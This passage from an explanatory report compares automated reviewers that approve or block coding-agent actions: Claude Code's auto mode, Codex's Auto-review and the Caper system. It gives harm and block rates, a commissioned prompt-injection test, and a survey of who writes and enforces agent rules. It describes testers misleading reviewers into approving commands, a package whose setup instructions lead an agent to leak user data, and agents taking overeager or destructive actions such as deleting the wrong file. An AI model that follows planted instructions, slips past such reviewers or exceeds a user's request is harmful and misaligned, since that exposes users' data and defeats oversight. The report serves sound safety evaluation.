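Wu and colleagues offer an alternative, Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and records which files change, which secrets the command reads and which connections it attempts. A model then reviews a short report of these effects. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper inside Claude Code, using the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second.

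The second set also paired each dangerous task with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. In Wu and colleagues' test software, a reviewer that read only the conversation let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the twins. With the report of effects, it let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins. The researchers were testing their own system, partly on tasks they had built to show its advantage, and a malicious program could behave well during the trial run. Still, the paired results are strong evidence that stricter instructions cannot make up for missing information, because a reviewer that doesn't know what a command will do can only become safer by blocking more harmless work.

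Auto mode has spread despite these results. It became the default for individual and team subscriptions in August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan by 12 November. Sessions that run without a user or use a configuration for health data still start with manual approval.

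### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies first on a sandbox, where the agent can read files, edit the project and run local commands without asking. Requests to go further, such as to reach the internet or edit files elsewhere, used to need the user's approval. With Auto-review, a separate agent decides instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what this reviewing agent should block: sending private data to untrusted places, searching for credentials, weakening security and causing irreversible damage.

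OpenAI's reviewer has access to more information than Anthropic's. It reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. This access lets it check where a value came from, but also exposes it to planted text. After three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer still checks it and may deny it again.

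*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the use of an AI reviewer inside OpenAI. In a typical set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of these denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user saw three prompts instead of 720.

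The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had already approved. The remaining 0.9% would be its false-positive rate if those users had always been right. But Trębacz and colleagues say that users approve commands without fully understanding them, so some of the denials may have been correct.

The safety figures come mostly from synthetic cases. Auto-review blocked 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injection attacks that tried to run code or send data outside. When the researchers included attacks that delete or alter data, the block rate for prompt injection fell to 90.2%. They say that most of the additional misses were not very serious and that researchers often agreed with Auto-review's decisions. Auto-review missed about 10% of overeager actions and Anthropic's reviewer missed 17%, but these rates do not show which reviewer is better because synthetic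 cases may be easier than real ones.

Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee. It checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent that deletes the wrong file inside the project never triggers a review. Ji and colleagues found the same gap in auto mode.

### A prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned

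Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and published the results in its product announcement, so it had an interest in the outcome. Trajectory Labs withheld the 72 attack scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times against each model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | With the reviewer | Without the reviewer |
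|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The test in the first row could hardly have detected any benefit from a reviewer, although Anthropic presents it as evidence for auto mode. Without a reviewer, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts. The clearest effect of a reviewer is in the Codex row, where successful attacks fell from 137 to 42 out of 720.

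No successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean that attacks are impossible. The ten runs of a scenario are not independent, and with 72 scenarios, an attack type that works 4% of the time could easily be missing from the set. The attacks were tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and were new to every model in the table. A determined attacker would tune them on the current one. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out, and the test didn't include either company's own browser extension.

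Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against some of these attacks, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic already knew about, so the results on unseen attacks are better evidence. The stronger reviewer caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

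Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants independent confirmation of the injection results. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a second package, which secretly sends the user's data to an attacker. The command looks like ordinary setup. As with the scripts in Wu and colleagues' tests, the reviewer never reads the code that does the harm. Willison prefers to keep dangerous data and tools away from the agent.

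### Who writes and enforces the rules

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, May 2026) surveyed 59 research papers and 21 agent products. In 13 of the papers and 14 of the products, someone can write rules for an agent. The survey counts each set of rules in a product separately, and a paper or product can appear in more than one row of its table.

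| | Research papers | Products |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rules** | | |
| End users | 0 | 4 sets of rules |
| Developers or administrators | 9 | most sets of rules |
| A model, with human review | 4 | 0 |
| **What enforces them** | | |
| The agent's own compliance | 0 | 5 sets of rules |
| A second model | 4 | 1 |
| Software that applies fixed rules | 7 | several |

The counts are approximate because the survey's totals don't always match the systems it names, but the pattern is clear. Researchers mostly assume that a developer or administrator writes exact rules for software to enforce, whereas end users of products write instructions in ordinary language and often rely only on the agent to obey them. In Claude Code, for example, these instructions go in a `CLAUDE.md` file.

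Such instructions often cannot be turned into fixed rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in `CLAUDE.md` files and used a model to estimate that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them. Human annotators' labels suggested a considerably lower share. For instance, a permission rule can block a particular command, but it cannot inspect a file's contents to enforce "never commit secrets". A model reviewer can at least try to enforce such rules, and auto mode's reviewer, like the agent, reads `CLAUDE.md`.

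Wang, Li and Tian argue that people must keep the final say, partly because none of the 21 products they surveyed relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That finding was already out of date, because Auto mode and Auto-review both make this check and came out before the survey, whose tables include neither. Since then, a product has also introduced rules that a model drafts and a user approves, through `/auto-mode-setup`.

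Their other arguments do not depend on what companies sell. A request such as "clean up old branches" may not contain enough information to tell which branches the user meant, and a better model cannot supply it. The 52 overeager actions and Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests both support this. The reviewer can refer such decisions to the user, but only if it detects the ambiguity, and the user still has to read the prompt.
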